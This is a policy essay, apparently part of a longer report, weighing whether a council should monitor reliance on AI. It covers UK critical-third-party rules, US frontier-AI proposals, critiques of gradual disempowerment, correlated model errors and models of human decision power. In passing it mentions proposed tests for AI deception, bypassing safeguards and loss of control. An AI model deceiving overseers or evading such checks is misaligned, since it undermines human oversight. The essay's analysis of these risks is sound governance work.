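The advisers illustrated the lack of substitutes with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows computers. They dated it to July 2025, but it happened in July 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025), the disruption cost banks $1.15 billion. The outage had nothing to do with AI models. That helps the case for existing regulators, because general rules for technology suppliers would cover both AI and ordinary software.

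The difficulty of monitoring AI at all tops the advisers' ranking. Even developers may not have an accurate picture of their own systems. A company can't explain what it doesn't understand, even if a supervisor can force it to hand over information. A new council would have the same difficulty and would probably start with fewer technical staff.

Two of the advisers' observations are harder for defenders of existing regulators to answer. The first is that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors. The second is that the failure of an AI system running the power grid or a telephone network could paralyse digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis, even if a bank supervisor had inspected every AI system in every bank.

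Cecchetti and colleagues also considered a future in which people rely on AI so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves. They warned that this could lead to "extreme societal dependency", with lasting consequences for society even if the AI behaved ethically. This concern, surprising in a report on financial stability, is close to the second half of a dependence council's mandate. But the report presents it as a potential development, separate from its ranked list, and its main policy proposals address other problems. They include changes to banks' capital requirements, stronger circuit breakers that halt trading, labels for financial products that use AI, and more staff for supervisors. These are sensible tools for a financial regulator, but none would help people keep skills they were losing to AI.

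### The Financial Stability Board's warning

On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. His most immediate concern was that the most advanced AI models would make cyberattacks more dangerous (FSB, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and called on financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from disruption. He wrote that these risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

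The letter shows how useful an existing body can be. Bailey could use an established channel to directly warn the officials who run the world's largest financial systems. A new council might need years to gain that access. However, Bailey could only ask governments to act on AI models, and the FSB was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", neither of which covers schools or courts.

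Adrian (2026), a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, had proposed more specific work a month earlier in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*: mapping AI dependencies across the financial system, setting minimum standards for key providers and planning for outages that hit many firms together. Adrian also warned regulators against favouring a small set of approved providers, since firms would then rely on the same ones and fail together.

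### The UK's rules for critical suppliers

The UK already has much of what Mendonca and Baily describe. The Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, as the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) sets out. Three regulators then oversee the supplier together: the Bank of England; its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave.

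According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, these regulators can make rules for designated suppliers, gather information from them and take enforcement action. The rules give them several ways to find out whether a supplier is prepared:

- The supplier must test how it would cope with disruptive scenarios and rehearse its plan for managing an incident, under rules from the PRA (2024).
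- It must report serious incidents in stages, both to the regulators and to the financial firms affected, and assess its own compliance, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains.
- The regulators can ask for a "section 166 report", for which a skilled outsider collects information from inside the company, according to Claims Journal (2024).

These powers would suit an AI provider well. If most British banks used one company's model to screen payments for fraud, and the Treasury designated that company, the regulators could make it rehearse a day without the model and send in an expert to check its answers. They could probably also act if the model stayed online but began to let fraud through. The FCA's rules (2024) count a service "not performing as intended" as disruption, so a supplier must report a serious failure even if its servers never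 went down.

Designation doesn't relieve banks of their responsibility to check their suppliers and plan for failures, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear. The Treasury also says, in a statement quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, that designation implies no judgement about a service's quality, security or reliability. That should reduce the danger Adrian describes, although a cautious bank may still prefer a supplier that three regulators oversee.

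### Nine companies, mostly without AI models

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names four large cloud providers: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK.

Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five suppliers on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. BlackRock supplies investment-management technology and Bloomberg supplies financial data. The other three, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, provide payment services or other software that financial firms rely on.

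None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which together with Google have most of the business market for language models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but their designated subsidiaries are on the list as the largest cloud providers to British finance. The regulators oversee only the services that are critical to the financial system, and the July announcement doesn't specify whether these include AI models that banks use through the cloud.

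The law already allows the Treasury to fill this gap, so leaving it open is a choice. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden replied that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability, but thought that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. She also expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the cloud designations in July and suggested that specific AI firms might need to follow at some point. By then, outside suppliers' AI was present in over half of the systems that mattered most, as Wraight (2026) reported in November in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

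Designating cloud companies first may be reasonable, because when a cloud service fails, the models running on it fail too, while a bank can sometimes replace one model with another in an afternoon. But a flaw in a popular model could affect banks on all four clouds at once, and overseeing cloud services would do little to prevent that.

Existing regulators have also been slow. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage that hit numerous financial firms in October 2025, when the regulators had their new powers but no designated companies to use them on. In April 2026 Hillier was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly. This three-year delay weakens the argument that existing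 regulators can act quickly, but a council would need its own law and rules before it could start.

The EU acted faster and more broadly. In November 2025 it named 19 critical technology suppliers, using the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. Besides the big cloud companies, they include IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. However, European regulators may still have limited control over American cloud providers, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. A new national council would face the same jurisdictional limits.

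The UK's information should improve soon. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require the financial firms they cover to report incidents, keep a register of their important suppliers and submit it every year. The FCA (2026) plans to use these registers to find candidates for designation. The registers will reveal a shared AI model only if banks record what their suppliers' software runs on as well as who sold it.

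### Could hospitals, schools and courts copy finance?

Most other sectors have nothing comparable. A health regulator can usually inspect a hospital, but may have no power over the company that runs its triage tool. Schools and courts generally have even fewer ways to oversee suppliers, and courts have good reasons to limit government inspections. When people ask a chatbot at home about their health or marriage, they may not be using a regulated service.

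Defenders of existing regulators answer that other sectors can copy the British rules. A health ministry could ask hospitals to register their AI suppliers, designate the few whose failure would endanger patients, and make those suppliers rehearse for such a failure. This would deal with the shared triage tool without a central council, and the work would be done by people who know what happens in an emergency department. Energy and transport regulators could do the same, starting with the services where an outage would do the most harm.

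This works well for a supplier that matters a great deal to one sector, but less well for one that matters somewhat to every sector. The UK's legal test does not use a fixed percentage, but a simple example shows the problem. If the regulators for banks, hospitals, ports, electricity and welfare each designated any company that supports at least 30% of their sector's critical services, a company that supports 40% of critical services in banking and none elsewhere would be designated. A company that supports 20% in each sector would not be, even though its failure would disrupt all five at once, when hospitals might most need electricity and staff most need to get to work.

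Regulators could fix this by combining their registers. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA already use one template and one portal for the reports they receive, and British and EU regulators have agreed to cooperate on overseeing suppliers. If health and energy regulators used the same template, a small team could add up the totals and identify a company with a 20% share in every sector.

Suppliers would probably welcome some coordination too. If ten sectors copied the rules separately, a cloud company might have to run ten sets of tests for ten regulators. When Bloomberg was designated, its European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key". But the more the regulators coordinate, the more they resemble a council. They would need a team to maintain the combined register, organise tests across sectors and decide which regulator should deal with a supplier that falls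 between sectors. Mendonca and Baily's own account of 2008 supports having such a team, because they recall that regulation was scattered among many agencies, none of which had a complete picture.

The team could be much smaller than a dependence council, because the sector regulators would keep their powers and most of their data. This is a strong alternative for correlated reliance. It would start from rules that already work in theory, and governments could extend it one sector at a time.

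Copying the rules would do much less to protect human influence, because the UK regime is designed to keep services running. A bank that let AI make every lending decision, with excellent backups and no outages, could satisfy every rule about its suppliers while its loan officers forgot how to judge an application. A regulator could also require people to review certain decisions, and courts or welfare offices could adopt similar rules. Those rules would protect people's say over individual decisions, but regulators still wouldn't know whether people were losing bargaining power across the whole economy.

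Mendonca and Baily accept that their financial plan doesn't address the possible loss of jobs to AI, which they consider "a deeper and far more consequential challenge" than the risk to banks. For that, they propose retraining, better broadband and lessons in digital skills. These could help people find work if there are still jobs they can do better or more cheaply than AI. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, such jobs may become scarce, and a supervisor responsible for keeping the payment system running has no reason to look for signs of this.

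## The case that dependence is the wrong target for a new body

Supporters of a council and defenders of existing regulators agree that somebody should monitor dependence on AI. Others would rather governments use their limited time and expertise to catch dangerous models before companies release them. Still others doubt that people would let AI take away their influence.

### Dangerous models first

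A legislature can found only a limited number of agencies in a few years, and few people who can test advanced AI will work for a government salary. The main argument for starting with dangerous models is that a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could kill a great many people soon after its release, whereas society would lose influence to AI over years. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis warned that within 18 months, open-source models could pose serious cyber, biological and nuclear threats beyond any government's control, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

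Testing models is also more manageable than monitoring dependence. A handful of companies make the most advanced models, and release is an obvious time to check them, whereas dependence builds up in millions of places with no obvious time to check it.

A new agency can also take on too much. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law, advises policymakers to add new duties only with the staff, money and legal powers to carry them out. By that reasoning, an agency that can't yet test models properly shouldn't start monitoring dependence as well, for example by counting AI triage tools.

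### What four proposals would examine

Four American proposals from 2026 show which AI institutions are getting attention. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body funded mostly by the industry. OpenAI wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that already evaluates some models before release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, outlines a cabinet-level Department of AI. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, calls for a temporary commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*.

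| Proposal | What the body would examine | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan for CAISI (June) | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks; loss of control; progress towards AI that improves itself | No, it would recommend changes |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Help with cyberattacks and biological weapons; attempts to bypass safeguards; deception | Yes, once its tests had proved reliable |
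| Sanders and Casar's department (September) | Developers' plans; dangerous capabilities at every stage of a model's life | Yes |
| Baird's commission (October) | The duties of government, AI developers and AI users; information sharing; international agreements | No, it would advise Congress |

None of the four includes society's reliance on AI among the things to monitor. Hassabis would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and exempt the rest. The standards body would probably miss a triage tool built on a cheap, two-year-old model, even if a hundred hospitals used it.

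Human influence comes up, but either outside the remit or in a narrower sense. Hassabis ends by asking what economic models would help everyone thrive and what values people want to live by, but he leaves these questions to society as a whole rather than to a particular body. OpenAI asks whether people can still guide advanced AI once AI speeds up its own development. That question covers people's influence over AI research, but not over wages, welfare claims or elections.

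Sanders and Casar use "disempowerment" to mean something an AI system could plan and carry out, but in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, no AI has to plan anything. Their department could therefore judge every model harmless while people still lost influence.

Even so, their bill might do more about gradual disempowerment than a council would. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what AI would need to replace people in most roles. If the ban worked, it would prevent the disempowerment that a council could only report. The bill would do less about correlated reliance. Casar said it would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the AI that hospitals already use is enough to cause a shared outage.

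Of the proposed bodies, Baird's commission could most easily cover dependence, because it would ask what organisations that use AI should be responsible for and how agencies should share information. One precedent Baird cites is a task force that urged US intelligence agencies to move from a "need to know" to a "need to share" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Supporters of a dependence council similarly complain that each regulator sees only one sector. But as with Sunstein's proposed commission, much would depend on what the members chose to ask.

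### Is political capacity really that scarce?

The progress of these proposals suggests that it is, at least in Washington. Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running before the end of 2026. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

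The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six AI developers. Its plan lets the director of national intelligence permit an industry-run standards body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no legal authority.

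CAISI had no leader by 9 November, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). A House discussion draft would establish CAISI in law, as a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains, but the draft's key terms concern catastrophic risk and the most advanced models.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Baird wants the commission to issue its first report after six months and to prepare Congress to act by spring. Even if Congress created the commission in January, that report would not arrive until July.

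Plans to deal with catastrophic risk are moving slowly even though the heads of leading labs are asking for regulation, so a council on a slower and less dramatic danger will probably have a harder time. But dropping the council would not have got the executive order signed. The two jobs also need different people, since someone who can map hospital suppliers usually can't test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Britain designated its critical suppliers while also running an institute that evaluates advanced AI. Scarcity is therefore a stronger reason to keep a council small than to have none.

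### What a test before release would miss

Suppose a triage model passes every test in January, when three hospitals use it. By December a hundred hospitals use it, and most have stopped training nurses to do triage by hand. The model hasn't changed. It still fails on 1% of days and would still pass the same tests. All the extra danger comes from how many hospitals use it and what they can no longer do without it, and testers would not find that by examining the model.

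People can also lose influence gradually, even when no single use of AI is dangerous. A welfare officer who accepts an AI's ranking of claims on a busy afternoon may be acting sensibly. But if every officer does so every afternoon for ten years, the officers may lose the ability to judge a claim.

OpenAI partly accepts that testing at release is not enough, and proposes regular outside assessments as well because capabilities can change between releases. But the assessors would visit the labs to look at their security, their internal use of AI and their progress towards self-improving systems, so they would have no reason to visit hospitals that use AI.

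This reply shows that a council could find dangers that model testing can't, but not that those dangers are more urgent. A government that could afford only one of the two might still reasonably choose the tests.

### People may fight back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts the disempowerment hypothesis. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation and surveillance, pile up until society collapses. In both scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and nobody resists hard enough to stop it. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

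Jedlička describes several social mechanisms, or recurring causes of change, that could send events in another direction:

- People act on what they believe. If customers think that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may likewise turn against it, even if bad management was the real cause.
- People organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.
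- Early choices can be hard to reverse. An 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use, and early decisions about AI models could last in the same way.
- Countries differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore unlikely.
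- People may become attached to AI or resent it. In one experiment, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to win it back.

Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it alarmed people enough to prevent it.

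This is a fair criticism of how smoothly people lose influence in the original story, but the history is less reassuring than it looks. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and predicts attempts at revolt, which might fail. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers, and a film studio that could make a series without writers would have much less reason to negotiate.

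Some of the mechanisms could also deepen dependence. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and who defend it against its opponents. Attachment to AI and choices that are hard to reverse would help their side. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that crushed the unrest could end up stronger. So if the critique is right, the future is less predictable but not clearly safer. The critique also doesn't weaken the case for monitoring correlated reliance, since a shared outage can happen however people feel about AI.

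### AI may spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University question the speed of the change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI research, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A lab may improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They compare AI mainly to electricity, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, until owners redesigned whole buildings around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, courts, unions and regulators will have time to adapt, and many people will move into jobs that involve supervising AI.

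One of their examples is awkward for this argument. They discuss a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. They cite such failures as a reason adoption in medicine will be slow. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when the researchers published their results. Medicine as a whole can be slow to adopt AI while many hospitals quickly adopt the same flawed product.

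Ordinary institutions can also be slow, as Britain's delay in designating critical suppliers showed. They need to adapt faster than dependence grows, and the history of electricity doesn't show whether they will.

Slow adoption would make a council's job easier by giving it more time to build its early records. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, partly by monitoring how people use it and how it fails. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to drastic restrictions than to keeping a register.

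### When monitoring is worth the trouble

Doubt about whether people will lose their influence can be a reason to monitor, because a government that already knew the answer would have little to learn from a council.

A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that losing human influence would do 100 units of harm, and that a government could prevent it by acting early at a cost of 20. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the government should act without further evidence when *p* is above 20%. A perfect monitor would let it act only when necessary, which would save on average:

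$$\min(100p,\ 20) - 20p$$

No monitor would be perfect. Suppose a mediocre one raises the alarm in 60% of cases where the loss is coming and in 30% of cases where it isn't.

| Probability of the loss | Expected cost with no monitor | Saving from a perfect monitor | Saving from a mediocre monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 0 |

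The mediocre monitor saves nothing in three of the four rows because the government would make the same choice whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. If the government starts with a probability of 1%, an alarm raises it only to about 2%, so waiting is still better. If the government starts at 50%, hearing no alarm lowers the probability only to about 36%, so acting is still better.

The numbers are invented, and the savings don't include the cost of the monitor. But the example shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a council. The council's evidence has to be good enough to change a decision, and the government has to be able to act on it in time.

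### What would change minds

People who put model testing first should reconsider if models that passed their tests start to cause serious harm. The clearest case would be a fault that disrupted hospitals, ports and welfare offices at the same time, after testers had found nothing wrong with the model they all used. Supporters of a council should concede if registers showed that essential services rarely share a model or can switch to another within hours. They should also doubt their position if a released model did great harm that a better-funded testing office would probably have prevented.

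Whether protests against AI succeed matters more to the argument over Jedlička's critique than how many there are, since both sides can expect protests. The critique would look much weaker if strikes that once succeeded began to fail, and voters in countries with very different institutions kept demanding limits on AI without getting them. People who expect disempowerment should change their minds if workers and voters kept winning such limits after AI could do the work, and the limits lasted. Steady wages would be good evidence against disempowerment only in industries where AI could already replace most of the staff.

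The slow-diffusion argument is easier to check, at least in principle. For each essential service, somebody could record when it could no longer run without AI and when it first had a tested fallback. If the fallback usually came first, ordinary institutions would be keeping up, but if it usually came years later, they would be falling behind, even if AI was spreading slowly by historical standards.

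## Whether dependence and human influence can be measured

To record when a hospital became unable to run without AI, somebody first has to know how to tell. Financial regulators have begun to measure correlated reliance, with a list of indicators and, in Britain, some data. Researchers who study human influence have proposed careful definitions but have very little data about whole societies.

### What financial regulators try to count

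The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists dozens of indicators that regulators could use. Direct indicators measure a weakness itself, such as the number of critical services that run on one company's AI. Proxy indicators give only indirect evidence of a weakness, such as the number of AI patents that banks apply for. Patent applications are a weak sign of dependence because a bank can patent an invention and never use it, or rely completely on another company's AI and patent nothing.

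For reliance on suppliers, the main indicators are these:

| What regulators want to know | Suggested indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that suppliers provide; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI | Firms use different definitions |
| How much it matters | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans | Firms mostly judge this for themselves |
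| Whether firms share suppliers | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | Supply chains are long and hard to see |
| Whether firms could switch | Cost of switching and time it takes; number of competitive suppliers | Few regulators have studied it closely |
| Whether the whole system would suffer | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI | It depends on all the other answers |

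A health ministry could use most of this list with few changes. It would count the emergency departments that rely on outside AI for triage, instead of the big banks that rely on it for critical operations.

The data are much weaker than the list, though. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Firms also describe the same arrangement in different ways. If two banks license a model and each adapts it, one may report it as third-party and the other as internally developed. Regulators' surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers, who are better placed to know which customers share a model.

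Regulators know even less about whether AI makes firms trade alike. Direct measures, such as stress-test results, don't exist yet, so the Financial Stability Board suggests proxies like the number of firms using each popular model. It also acknowledges that there is still little evidence that AI has affected markets this way.

One study that it cites, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, takes a more promising approach. It found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in financial markets' trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This comes close to measuring dependence by what is lost when people stop using AI, at least for a short interruption. A council could do the same for hospitals. When a triage supplier had an outage, the council could check whether waiting times rose more at hospitals that use the supplier than at others. The comparison would reveal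 little about the effects of losing the tool for a month, but it would provide evidence without anyone having to switch the tool off.

### Britain's 53%

The Bank of England and the FCA published the results of their latest AI survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 financial firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers had implemented 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rated as highly material (especially important to the business), the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

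That looks like a big rise in dependence, but it depends on what one divides by. According to Wraight, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, compared with 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems went up. A little arithmetic gives the share of all AI systems that were both highly material and from an outside supplier:

$$2024:\ 0.35 \times 16\% \approx 5.6\% \qquad 2026:\ 0.53 \times 7\% \approx 3.7\%$$

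By this measure, reliance on important outside systems fell by about a third. But the number of highly material systems rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half. The percentage fell because firms reported many more minor systems. The regulators caution against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

For a council, the number of important systems matters more than their share of the total, since adding a hundred AI tools for writing memos lowers the share without making a bank's payments safer. But neither figure measures how many important systems share a supplier and could fail together.

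In the survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. For AI models, the top three made up 44% of the providers that firms named in the 2024 edition, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board. However, a bank might use a provider's model for its fraud checks or just for its staff newsletter, and these figures count relationships without measuring how much a firm depends on each one.

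Firms may not know enough to give better answers. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Most relied on their contracts and the supplier's assurances.

### Reliance hidden in other companies' products

Supplier market shares can make a market look much more diverse than it is. Suppose four companies each sell triage software to a different 25 of the 100 hospitals, and three of them built their software on the same AI model. Triage at 75 hospitals then relies on that model. Its developer may never have sold anything to a hospital, so its share in a table of hospital suppliers would be zero.

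Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of the percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. If four software companies each serve 25% of hospitals, the market scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. If three of them use the same AI model and the fourth uses a different one, counting by model instead of seller gives 75² + 25² = 6,250. Both calculations are correct, but only the second accounts for the shared model.

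The Financial Stability Board calls a supplier's own suppliers "nth-party" providers and considers them among the hardest to assess. Registers of contracts help only partly, because a company can download some models without signing a contract with the developer. Hospitals' copies of such a model would keep working if the developer went out of business, but if the model tended to miss strokes in young women, every copy would do the same. A council would therefore need to know which model and version each product uses, and what happens to the product if the developer's service stops. A register that hospitals updated once a year would sometimes be wrong, because a supplier might change the model overnight.

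Market share can exaggerate dependence too, if hospitals use a popular model only for discharge letters.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If every hospital used a different model, an outage at one developer would affect only one hospital, but the models could still make errors on the same patients.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

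Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. If each hospital picks one of the best tools, the hospitals may see fewer mistakes but have a larger share of the remaining mistakes in common.

Asking several models and going with the majority may not fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this approach with 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the gap between the majority and the best model may just reflect weaker models outvoting a better one.

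Multiple-choice tests probably make models look more alike than they would in a hospital. Test writers choose tempting wrong answers, so students working independently also pick the same ones. Sometimes a faulty question leads to the shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, and listed flawed questions as one possible reason. Its test had only 46 questions, too few to be conclusive.

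What matters to a patient is how often two models are wrong at once, which depends on their accuracy as well as their similarity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. That rises to 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26 and 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36.

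Those two correlations come from the experiment, which compared 15 models from five families. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With another kind of probe, mixing families slightly increased the shared errors, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Buying from different developers still protects well against outages, but it seems to protect only weakly against shared mistakes.

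Agreement between models is harder to use as an indicator because it isn't always a bad sign. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. But if all 20 had used perfect models for the same job, they would have rejected the same 75%. A council that counted only how many people every employer rejected couldn't tell whether the models were accurate or shared the same bias.

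To measure the mistakes that AI tools share, a council would need to know the correct answers. It could write 1,000 invented patient records, have a panel of doctors agree on how urgent each case was, and run the records through every triage tool on the market. It would then count the patients whom most of the tools wrongly sent home. Other doctors could judge the same records to show whether the tools share more mistakes than people do. The test would be fairly cheap and would need no real patient data.

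### Counting who can decide

Human influence is harder to count because it includes what people could do as well as what they do. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make part of it countable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the US research institute RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's model is about decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

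Suppose a welfare board has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members can win, so there are always ten minimal coalitions. What changes is who is in them:

| AI members on the board | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only | Fewest people in any winning coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
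| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With two AI members, every winning coalition still includes at least one person. With three, the AI members can decide alone, and the people can't win without at least one of them. A council that tracked only the size of a minimal coalition would miss this change, because that size is three in every row. If it tracked only the number of AI members, it would see a steady rise and might not notice that the step from two to three was different from the others.

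Two AI members can have considerable power if they run on the same model. Suppose they always vote together, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair is then on the winning side 87.5% of the time, because it loses only when all three people vote against it. Each person is on the winning side 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five members voted independently. The table would be the same in both cases, because it records which members could win together, not which ones tend to vote together. Correlated reliance can therefore reduce people's influence even if nobody changes the rules or adds another AI member.

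Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose influence. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions. For example, the welfare board might cut its human seats from five to three. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do in the table.

The remaining route, AI agenda control, is the easiest to overlook. It occurs when an AI system decides which options reach the people who choose. A board of five people might hold every vote but choose from three budgets that an AI system selected out of fifty. The voting record would suggest complete human control. A council would have to treat the shortlist as a decision too, and check how often the board demanded a budget that wasn't on it.

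In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A five-person board that makes every decision unanimously would also meet this condition, since its only winning coalition is the whole board. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless one also knows who is in them.

### When nobody votes

Most decisions that AI affects don't involve a vote. A welfare officer, for example, sees the AI's recommendation on a claim and either accepts or overrules it. Formally, the officer has all the power, so the obvious indicator of human influence is how often officers overrule the AI.

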